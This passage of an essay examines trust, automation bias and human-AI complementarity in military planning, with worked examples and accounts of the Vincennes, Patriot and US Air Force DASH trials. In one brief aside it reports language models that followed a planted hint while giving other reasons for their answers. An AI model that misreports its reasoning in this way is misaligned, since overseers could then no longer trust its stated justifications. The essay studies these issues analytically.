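The old planner was right on 80 routes, and the new one is right on 70 of those, so the score is 70/80, or 87.5%. A score of 100% would mean the update introduced no new errors. On three sets of real data, about criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for any error on a case the old version had answered correctly. Designers can raise the penalty to avoid more new errors, but this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

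The participants had simple errors to learn and found out quickly whether each decision was right. Officers who use a planner see few outcomes and may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked. Their mental models are probably vaguer before an update, which could make the update less disruptive, but they would also take longer to notice that the planner's errors had changed.

Before an update, a headquarters can run the old and new versions on the same set of past problems and list the cases that only the old one gets right. In the example, the list would contain ten valley routes, and telling the staff about them in one sentence would prevent most of the harm. Commanders could also refuse updates during an operation, but known faults would then remain for longer. Neither measure works if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone.

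### Understanding or predictable behaviour

People have argued since the 1960s over whether a computer should be a colleague or a tool. Tong traces the dispute to J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. Licklider hoped in 1960 that people would think with a computer as they do with a colleague whose skills supplement their own, while Engelbart in 1962 described computers as a means of increasing people's own abilities. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now argues for powerful tools under human control and against calling them teammates. Hepworth and colleagues see the role of machines in command shifting from tool to teammate, but for several principles of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet them, depending on the context.

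If shared understanding means only that operator and machine can each anticipate the other, a planning system could have it without understanding anything in the human sense. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) similarly count positive expectations about a system's behaviour as trust, whatever its motives, if any. They add that trust currently goes only from person to machine, because the AI does not form a view of the person's performance.

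For routine work, predictable behaviour is enough. Software can keep heavy trucks off weak bridges without having the drivers' safety as a goal. Predictable behaviour is not enough when events remove the reason for a plan. Suppose that an hour into the crossing, the division sends the fresh brigade north by another route. The attack on Lion would now serve no purpose, and soldiers would die in it. A company commander who knew the reason for the attack would report this and ask whether to go on. A search planner that scores plans by whether they capture Lion would predictably continue to recommend the attack.

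A language model given the purpose in its instructions might raise the problem. If it did so reliably across many unrehearsed situations, it would be hard to name a practical ability that the commander needed and the model lacked. The commander would not have to determine what goes on inside it.

Any test covers only some situations. If a lieutenant gives sensible answers to ten questions about the commander's intent, the commander can expect a sensible answer to the eleventh, partly because the two have had similar training and run similar risks. A language model may reach the same ten answers in a way that fails on the eleventh, as did the models that followed a planted hint while giving other reasons. The same test result is therefore weaker evidence about software than about an officer. But officers misread intent too, and a headquarters that tested its planning software on hundreds of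 varied cases might know the software's limits better than those of a newly arrived lieutenant.

Pfaff would instead ask whether the whole system of people, data and software fits its environment well enough to produce useful understanding and support sound judgement. By that standard, the planner does not have to understand the purpose of the crossing if someone who does can notice when that purpose changes. That person needs to see the planner's current goals and be free enough from other work to compare them with the latest orders.

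What officers call the planner may also affect what they tell it. An officer who thinks of it as a colleague is likely to leave out what any colleague would know, which is why the order for the river crossing did not mention the bridges.

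## Calibrated trust

A commander who understands a planner fairly well still has to decide, plan by plan, whether to act on its recommendations. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do its job when something depends on it, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. An officer may rely on a planner they do not trust because the general has ordered everyone to use it, or trust it but plan by hand because the request would take too long.

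People's reported trust in an AI system is a weak guide to how they act on its advice. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

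*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) distinguishes trust, which grows out of experience with a particular actor, from confidence, which rests on rules, tests and benchmarks. By that distinction, an officer using an AI planner for the first time can have only confidence in it, based on tests that other people ran.

Trust is calibrated when the operator relies on the system where it is right and not where it is wrong. Automation bias means following a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, as when a commander sends a convoy over a bridge because the planning system recommended it, despite an engineer's warning. It also produces errors of omission, as when nobody looks for a landslide because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

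### Why matching rates are not enough

Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and an operator accepts 80 of its recommendations. The two rates match, so the operator appears to trust the system exactly as much as it deserves. The individual cases could still look like this:

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Rejected | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

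One in five of the accepted recommendations is wrong, and so is one in five of the rejected ones. An operator who accepted 80% of recommendations at random would get the same results on average. A perfectly calibrated operator would also accept 80 recommendations, but all 80 would be right.

Counting right and wrong acceptances separately reveals the problem with this operator, but it can still make others look better than they are. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations, notes that a person who follows correct advice may simply have reached the same answer already. To find out, researchers need to know what the operator would have decided alone.

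### Measuring overreliance and underreliance separately

The usual procedure has three steps. The operator answers alone, sees the system's advice, and answers again. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for such data in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces them:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

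relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

An operator with low relative AI reliance throws away good advice (underreliance). One with low relative self-reliance gives in to bad advice (overreliance).

In an invented example, two officers each judge whether 100 roads are passable. Alone, each officer is right on 70 roads, and the system is right on 80. Each officer and the system are both right on 58 roads and both wrong on eight. Only the system is right on 22, and only the officer is right on 12. Neither officer changes an answer that matches the system's.

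| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice (22 chances) | 11 | 18 |
| Resisted wrong advice (12 chances) | 9 | 2 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 82% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 17% |
| Final answers that match the system's | 80 | 94 |
| Final answers that are right | 78 | 78 |

Both officers get 78 answers right, two fewer than the system alone, for opposite reasons. Officer A agrees with the system on exactly 80 roads, which looks like perfect calibration, but rejects half of the advice that would have helped. Officer B accepts almost all of the bad advice. Training that warned both officers against automation bias would help B and probably harm A.

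The ratios leave out the eight roads on which officer and system made the same mistake. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) deliberately excludes such cases because agreement from the start does not clearly show reliance. These cases may still be the most dangerous in a headquarters, since a planning system that repeats the commander's error makes the commander more confident in that error.

The ratios also need many cases. Officer A resisted wrong advice in 9 of 12 cases, so the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. As a system improves, cases where only the person is right become rarer, so overreliance is hardest to measure when operators have most reason to rely on the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, adds that researchers have done little to establish whether these measures are valid across fields. In a command post, there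 is often no first answer either, because few commanders work out their own forty-order plan before they look at the machine's.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn avoided these difficulties by using a small task with a known answer. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

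Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five pictures with feedback and no time limit. They then completed ten scored rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft and some of its features partly or completely hidden. After most answers, a supposed team member gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right or wrong.

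Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn compared people by their background in AI, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Among those who received advice from an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Beginners lean towards aversion, people who know a little lean towards automation bias, and experts fall somewhere in between.

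The curve shows who changed their answers but not whether they were right to do so. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, switching could improve an answer or spoil it, so a group that switched 25% of the time may have relied on the adviser better or worse than one that switched 16%. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart is sensible to defer to an adviser described as well tested.

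The expert end of the curve is also based on few people. The index ran from zero to one, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI perfectly. More puzzlingly, participants deferred most to a human when advisers were described as well tested but more to the AI when they were described as still in testing, perhaps because they thought even an unfinished algorithm more dependable than an untrained analyst.

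### West Point cadets and the public

The aircraft survey used the public as a stand-in for military personnel. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested that choice by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

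The study counted two outcomes in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the visible parts of the aircraft. It defined automation bias as switching to a wrong answer the AI recommended, and algorithm aversion as not switching to a right answer it recommended.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Automation bias, share of rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
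| Algorithm aversion, share of rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful because it covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI, and AI background. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the margins of error do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public).

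The figures for aversion are much harder to interpret. The shares are based on 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, about what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included. In many of those rounds, participants must have already given the right answer before the AI recommended it. They had nothing to switch to, yet would be counted as averse. If the cadets identified aircraft as well in these rounds as in practice, and the advice was right half the time, such cases would explain about 38 of the 44.4 percentage points in the cadets' aversion rate. Kahn and colleagues found aversion far more common than bias in both groups, but much of that difference may come from this way of counting. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

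Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education, which includes AI, helps explain their better results, but say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives the idea little support, because neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may also differ from other students in ways that led them to West Point. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, in return for a tiny course bonus. The public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI mistakes familiar to many students. Kahn and colleagues think this gap matters little because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but participants also had to decide how far to believe an algorithm, which does require it.

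The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person. The description made little difference to the public sample. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it is a sensible habit. But the researchers assigned the description independently of whether the advice was right, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate in this experiment. Officers trained to respect test results will be well calibrated only if those results accurately reflect how reliable the adviser is.

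### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

A third study came closer to a real decision than a survey on aircraft recognition, where each question has a correct answer and mistakes harm no one. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, participants would assess simulated targets using intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts, and the researchers would see which source they deferred to.

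Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits, but thinks it should trouble lawyers and ethicists who assume that officers will approve AI-generated targets without scrutiny.

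A commander who rejects more strike recommendations as the expected civilian harm rises may be perfectly calibrated rather than averse to the system. Suppose a commander considers hitting the wrong building nine times as bad as letting a genuine target go. Striking then makes sense only if the chance that the target is genuine exceeds 90%. If many civilians live in the building and the commander considers the mistake 49 times as bad, the chance has to exceed 98%.

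The Israeli result concerns aversion to AI because the source of the intelligence mattered, and it mattered more when more civilians were at risk. Even so, preferring human analysts is a mistake only if the system is at least as accurate as they are. Participants may also have valued something other than accuracy. For example, a commander can ask an intelligence officer how old a report is, and the officer will be held accountable for a careless reply.

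### Better calibration or only more acceptance

According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the Israeli study found that explainable features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. A gap in approval rates between the machine's and the analysts' recommendations can close because people approve more of the machine's strikes or fewer of the analysts'. For example, if a system recommends 100 strikes and 80 are sound, it matters whether the additional strikes people approve are among those 80.

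| | Sound ones approved (of 80) | Unsound ones approved (of 20) | Handled correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 48 | 12 | 56 |
| With details, more acceptance | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| With details, better calibration | 72 | 4 | 88 |

In the second row, officers approve four-fifths of all recommendations. They are no better than before at spotting unsound strikes, and they approve four more of them. The number of cases handled correctly still rises from 56 to 68, because most recommendations are sound and so are most of the additional ones approved. An experiment can therefore seem to show more appropriate reliance when participants have only become more likely to approve. To rule this out, researchers have to include recommendations they know are wrong and count separately how often participants approve them.

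*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of AI advice that draws on several kinds of data. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave the advice in separate parts. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. There was no detectable difference in how explanations affected people's responses to right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against taking its result as evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart. This is the pattern in the second row of the table, though much weaker.

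Some explanations made people worse at resisting bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that list the important features of a case with explanations that show similar examples. Examples led people to correct more of their own mistakes than lists of features did. But people who saw examples kept a right answer when given wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%, so the harm could be trivial or serious. A planner could easily give this kind of explanation, for instance by telling the commander that a similar crossing succeeded in last year's exercise. *Explain To Decide* describes another study in which explanations affected how often people took good advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted bad advice.

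By contrast, van de Merwe and colleagues found experiments on agent transparency in which a more open display helped people reject wrong proposals as well as accept right ones. The findings most likely conflict because the extra information differed in what it allowed people to check. For example, the commander could ask the engineers about the weight limit on the convoy's bridge. A fluent paragraph about why a plan is sound, or an example of a similar plan that worked, gives people nothing comparable to check and mainly makes the plan more attractive.

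Consistent with this reading, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that participants who made more use of the AI's explanations said they relied on the system more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. The evidence may have made people more sceptical, or sceptical people may have looked for it. If the detailed information in the Israeli experiments resembled evidence more than persuasion, the smaller gap may well reflect better judgement. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with some targets whose details contain a mistake that a careful officer could catch.

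### When people believe their own eyes

Officer cadets in Australia did not rely on an AI decision-support system, and they did no worse for ignoring it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, put 81 cadets in the role of a gunner who controls a remote weapon and protects a reconnaissance team. Each cadet watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached a team member or walked past. The stranger might carry a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. The rules allowed the gunner to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

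Some clips carried labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels had a detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the researchers caution against assuming that real systems would have no effect.

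The result makes sense if people rely on a machine when they can't judge for themselves. Viewers can see the rifle in the clip, so a label calling it a camera doesn't mislead them. An aircraft with a hidden tail is harder to identify, so advice can have more influence, and the public in the aircraft survey changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Nobody can tell by looking at a forty-order plan whether it will work. If the same tendency holds, officers will rely on a planner most when they are least able to notice its mistakes.

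### Time pressure, repetition and orders

Participants in all of these studies worked at a screen, with no enemy and nobody waiting for an answer. Field conditions differ in several ways, most of which probably increase reliance.

The aircraft surveys used time limits of seven and ten seconds to imitate the time pressure of battle. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined time pressure with hidden features. The increase was similar for advice from an AI and from a human analyst, so hurried people may rely on any adviser, not just on machines.

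Repetition is probably the greater danger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people commit more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. In the surveys, participants answered only ten questions, and the advice was wrong about half the time, which they could see in the easier rounds. An officer who reviews 20 recommendations a day from a planner that is right 99 times in 100 will see a bad one about once a week. On the days between, checking only adds work. Defense One (2026) reports a similar decline outside the armed forces, where Wharton business school researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results.

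The volume of recommendations makes this worse. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. Israeli personnel who hesitated over a handful of simulated strikes might behave differently on their third day of approving 50 a day. Nobody seems to have run an experiment long enough to find out. A headquarters could test this in training by planting a few wrong recommendations among several weeks of sound ones and comparing how many the staff catches in the first week and the last. It could not safely do this during an operation, since somebody might carry out a planted recommendation.

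Unlike survey participants, who are free to refuse advice, officers work under rules on which recommendations to act on and how sure to be. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with operator bias. A Georgia Tech analysis (2026) goes further and attributes the successes and failures of decision-support systems in war mostly to organisations. It holds that loose Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias in civilian deaths in Gaza. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) recounts allegations that reviews there took about 20 seconds per target, which Kahn and colleagues believe were probably misreported.

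If an army sets its thresholds for acting on a system's output too low, better-calibrated operators will not help much, because their orders leave them little to decide. Tests like the ones on cadets can identify officers who trust a system too much, but they cannot detect thresholds that are set too low.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Two disasters illustrate too little and too much trust in automation, although neither is a clear-cut example. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues describe this as harm from algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output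 under extreme stress.

The US Navy's investigation of the USS Vincennes, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards them, and one of them linked it to a military code. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. The ship's Aegis system supplied figures from which the crew had to work out what the aircraft was, so they had no machine identification to accept or reject. They misread correct information, and a display that showed plainly whether the aircraft was climbing might have helped them more than training in how far to trust the system.

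During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks, classifies and can engage aircraft and missiles, destroyed two allied aircraft. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, and another Patriot engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Three airmen died in the two incidents. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that routinely defaulted to the automated settings.

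The British Ministry of Defence's investigation into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The classification rules were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and reported that its operators had learned to trust the software. So the crews may not have developed automation bias by themselves, because their organisation had taught them to rely on the system. That reliance was reasonable for the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers had in mind.

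The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights in the 2003 Iraq war. Suppose, for illustration, that missile-defense software mistook one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile. It would classify 99.99% of friendly flights correctly but still raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

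A crew that knew only the first figure would have every reason to fire, but one that knew the second would want to spend part of its minute asking whether friendly aircraft were nearby. This would have been difficult for the battery that shot down the Tornado, because its own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States.

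## When a commander and a machine together decide better than either alone

The Patriot crews had about a minute to overrule software that classified nearly every aircraft correctly. A commander who reviews a planner's courses of action has a similar task, usually with more time. The review is worth the effort only if it leads to better plans than the planner would have produced alone.

Complementarity is the case where a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two alone:

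result of the pair > the higher of (result of the person alone, result of the machine alone)

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines synergy as a human and a machine together outperforming either alone, and augmentation as the pair outperforming the human alone. Augmentation is easy to achieve with a good machine. A staff whose own plans work 60% of the time can reach 90% by approving every plan from a machine whose plans work 90% of the time, while contributing nothing. An army may still accept augmentation without synergy where law or policy requires a person to decide.

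Complementarity can also involve more than choosing well between two answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and a machine that exchange information may reach an answer neither proposed at first.

### What a veto is worth

In a hypothetical headquarters, 90% of the AI planner's courses of action are viable, compared with 60% of the staff's. The commander reads each AI plan and can veto it in favor of the staff's plan. The table shows what happens to 100 AI plans under two commanders. Both veto half of the bad plans, but one also vetoes 10% of the good plans and the other 5%.

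| | A tenth of good plans vetoed | A twentieth of good plans vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans kept (of 90) | 81 | 85.5 |
| Bad plans vetoed (of 10) | 5 | 5 |
| All plans vetoed | 14 | 9.5 |
| Viable replacements from the staff | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Viable plans in the end | 89.4 | 91.2 |

The first commander does slightly worse than the planner alone, despite being five times as likely to veto a bad plan as a good one. Vetoing a bad plan gains 0.6 viable plans on average, because the staff's replacement works 60% of the time, while vetoing a good plan loses 0.4. The commander's five correct vetoes therefore gain 3 viable plans, but the nine wrong ones lose 3.6. With five correct vetoes, the commander would break even by wrongly vetoing 7.5 of the 90 good plans, or about 8%.

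The same reasoning works for any headquarters. Let m be the share of the planner's courses of action that are viable, s the share of the staff's, and b the share of bad plans that the commander vetoes. The share of good plans that the commander can afford to veto is then:

w = b × s(1 − m) / (m(1 − s))

If 90% of the planner's plans are good, and the commander's replacement for a vetoed plan is good 60% of the time whether or not the vetoed plan was, then vetoes improve results only when the commander is more than six times as likely to veto a bad plan as a good one. If the planner improves to 95%, the factor rises to about 13.

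This assumes the staff does as well on the problems where the planner fails as on the rest, but some problems are hard for everyone. If the staff's plans work only 30% of the time where the planner's fail, but still 60% overall, the commander can veto at most 4.5% of the good plans without doing worse than the planner alone. The second commander would then end up just below 90%.

The commander could also send a vetoed plan back to the planner. If the second attempt were viable 90% of the time, regardless of what was wrong with the first, even the first commander would end up with a viable plan 93.6% of the time. But a planner that overlooked a destroyed bridge because its map was old will use the same map again. If every second attempt repeated the fault of the first, the commander would be back at the planner's original 90%. Sending a plan back helps most when the commander adds something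 the planner lacked, as the operator of COA-GPT did by asking for control of the air.

### What experiments with people and AI have found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

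The human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but scored 0.23 below the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.39 to −0.07). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pair scored at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores. In most of these settings, leaving the work to one of the two would have produced a better measured result.

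The result depended heavily on who was stronger alone. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same interface and the same 73% accurate AI for several tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI alone. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer, but they did not test this.

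The kind of task also mattered. Pairs showed a loss when they chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and a gain when they created something (0.19), though the gain was small and could be due to chance. In military planning, approving one of three courses of action is a choice, while drafting or correcting one is closer to creation, so the evidence is least encouraging for the final approval. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either measure.

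The average combines experiments with very different results, and the researchers could not explain most of the differences. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall loss or gain.

Newer AI has not yet reversed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and humans audited 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying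 figures may be wrong.

In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that explanations helped pairs beat the better of the person or the machine alone. Pairs that divided the work did better on both measures. These associations come from comparisons across different experiments, and the researchers treat them as ideas to test.

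### Where the extra performance can come from

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits earlier work by Hemmer and colleagues with identifying differences in information and in ability as two sources of complementarity. For example, a commander may have just heard that the enemy's guns are short of ammunition, which the AI planner doesn't know, while the planner can compare thousands of timings, which the commander can't do. Neither difference helps if both partners fail on the same problems.

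Different information or abilities seem to have helped a person and a language model order stock better together than either did alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) started with order quantities proposed by a conventional algorithm, which were then adjusted by a person, by a language model, or by a person who had seen the model's version. With the same demand and deliveries in every condition, the pair scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the 0.484 of the better partner alone. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment tested only three scenarios.

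A machine can also help its partner contribute more by showing where its own advice is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave people advice from several AI systems that were all right 66% of the time. The systems differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). When the separation was better, more people beat both their own first answers and the AI. Each 0.1 rise on the scale went with an improvement of about two percentage points relative to the better of the two.

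In the invented headquarters, a planner might mark 20 of its 100 plans as doubtful and catch eight of the ten bad ones that way. Replacing all 20 with the staff's plans would gain nothing, since 78 good plans from the planner and 12 from the staff again make 90. But the commander now has only 20 plans to study instead of 100. If the commander reads them carefully and vetoes seven of the eight bad plans and three of the twelve good ones, 93 plans end up viable. However, the marks are reliable only if the planner's confidence is, and the radio model's confidence did not fall when the enemy set up decoys.

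### The US Air Force's trials of 2025

The US Air Force has publicly compared planning software with its own personnel in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, companies write software alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The first sprint took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

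The second, in July, was about choosing a weapon for a target already identified. Six companies and a team of military programmers took part. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software gave recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

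That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent twelve seconds on each would need an hour per problem. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time, though a single correction would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 solutions would be invalid. The volume is useful only if the software ranks good solutions first. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said the software ranked solutions by the commander's intent, but he gave no figure for how good the highest-ranked ones were.

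The public accounts also differ on the size of the advantage. Ohlund described recommendations sixteen times as fast and thirty times as many options. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in the programme, recalled about eight seconds against 16 minutes, which is 120 times as fast, and ten options against three. The two men may have been describing different measurements.

Claude added that the machine's options were not always viable. In his example, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. The War Zone's report, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, uses "hallucinations", a word that usually refers to facts a language model has invented. The plan in Claude's example instead left out a relevant condition, an error that an experienced operator has a fair chance of catching.

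The best-known figures come from the third sprint, in September, when American, Canadian and British operators worked on whole courses of action. In that sprint, 97% of the best system's recommendations were "viable and tactically valid", and the tools took less than a minute. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, that people typically needed about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options met the standard. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations this time.

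In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), he explained why the comparison overstates the machine's advantage. The company behind the 97% result had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written briefing into a form its software could use. The operators got about 20 pages to read and an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, under deliberate stress. They worked with unclassified substitutes for the data they knew. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

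The figures also compare the best of several tools with typical people. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best of several crews, or average both sides. Neither account gives the number of plans behind the percentages. The simulation only partly included the weather, which had caused the error in Claude's example, and people added airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

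The most important figure for judging complementarity would be the viability of plans that operators finished with the software's help, but neither account reports it. The formula for vetoes shows how hard the operators' task would have been. The table applies the formula to the invented headquarters, to the figures from the third sprint, and to a planner that has to work with messy data. The 70% used for that planner is a guess.

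| Planner alone | Staff alone | How much likelier a veto of a bad plan must be than of a good one | Good plans the commander can afford to veto when catching half the bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 48% | 35 times | 1.4% |
| 90% | 60% | 6 times | 8% |
| 70% | 60% | 1.6 times | 32% |

With the sprint's figures, even a commander who vetoed every bad plan and no good ones would reach only 98.4%, because the staff's replacements work less than half the time. Few people could improve on such a planner by rejecting its plans, though a commander of ordinary judgement could if the planner were using unprepared data.

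Operators may gain more by fixing the machine's plans than by writing their own. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, called some of the machine's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Finishing such a plan is a different task from drafting one in 19 minutes, and operators may be good at it even if they draft poorly.

A larger trial in May 2026 combined three steps: working out what can be done about a target, choosing the weapon and building the course of action. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes one participant on speed, a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task and completed five or six with the software. In July, Ohlund was still analysing the data and said that early trends resembled those of 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). ExecutiveGov's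 *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, on a later sprint, mentions measurements of the operators' workload but gives no performance figures.

### Other ways to share a decision

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Researchers have proposed several other arrangements.

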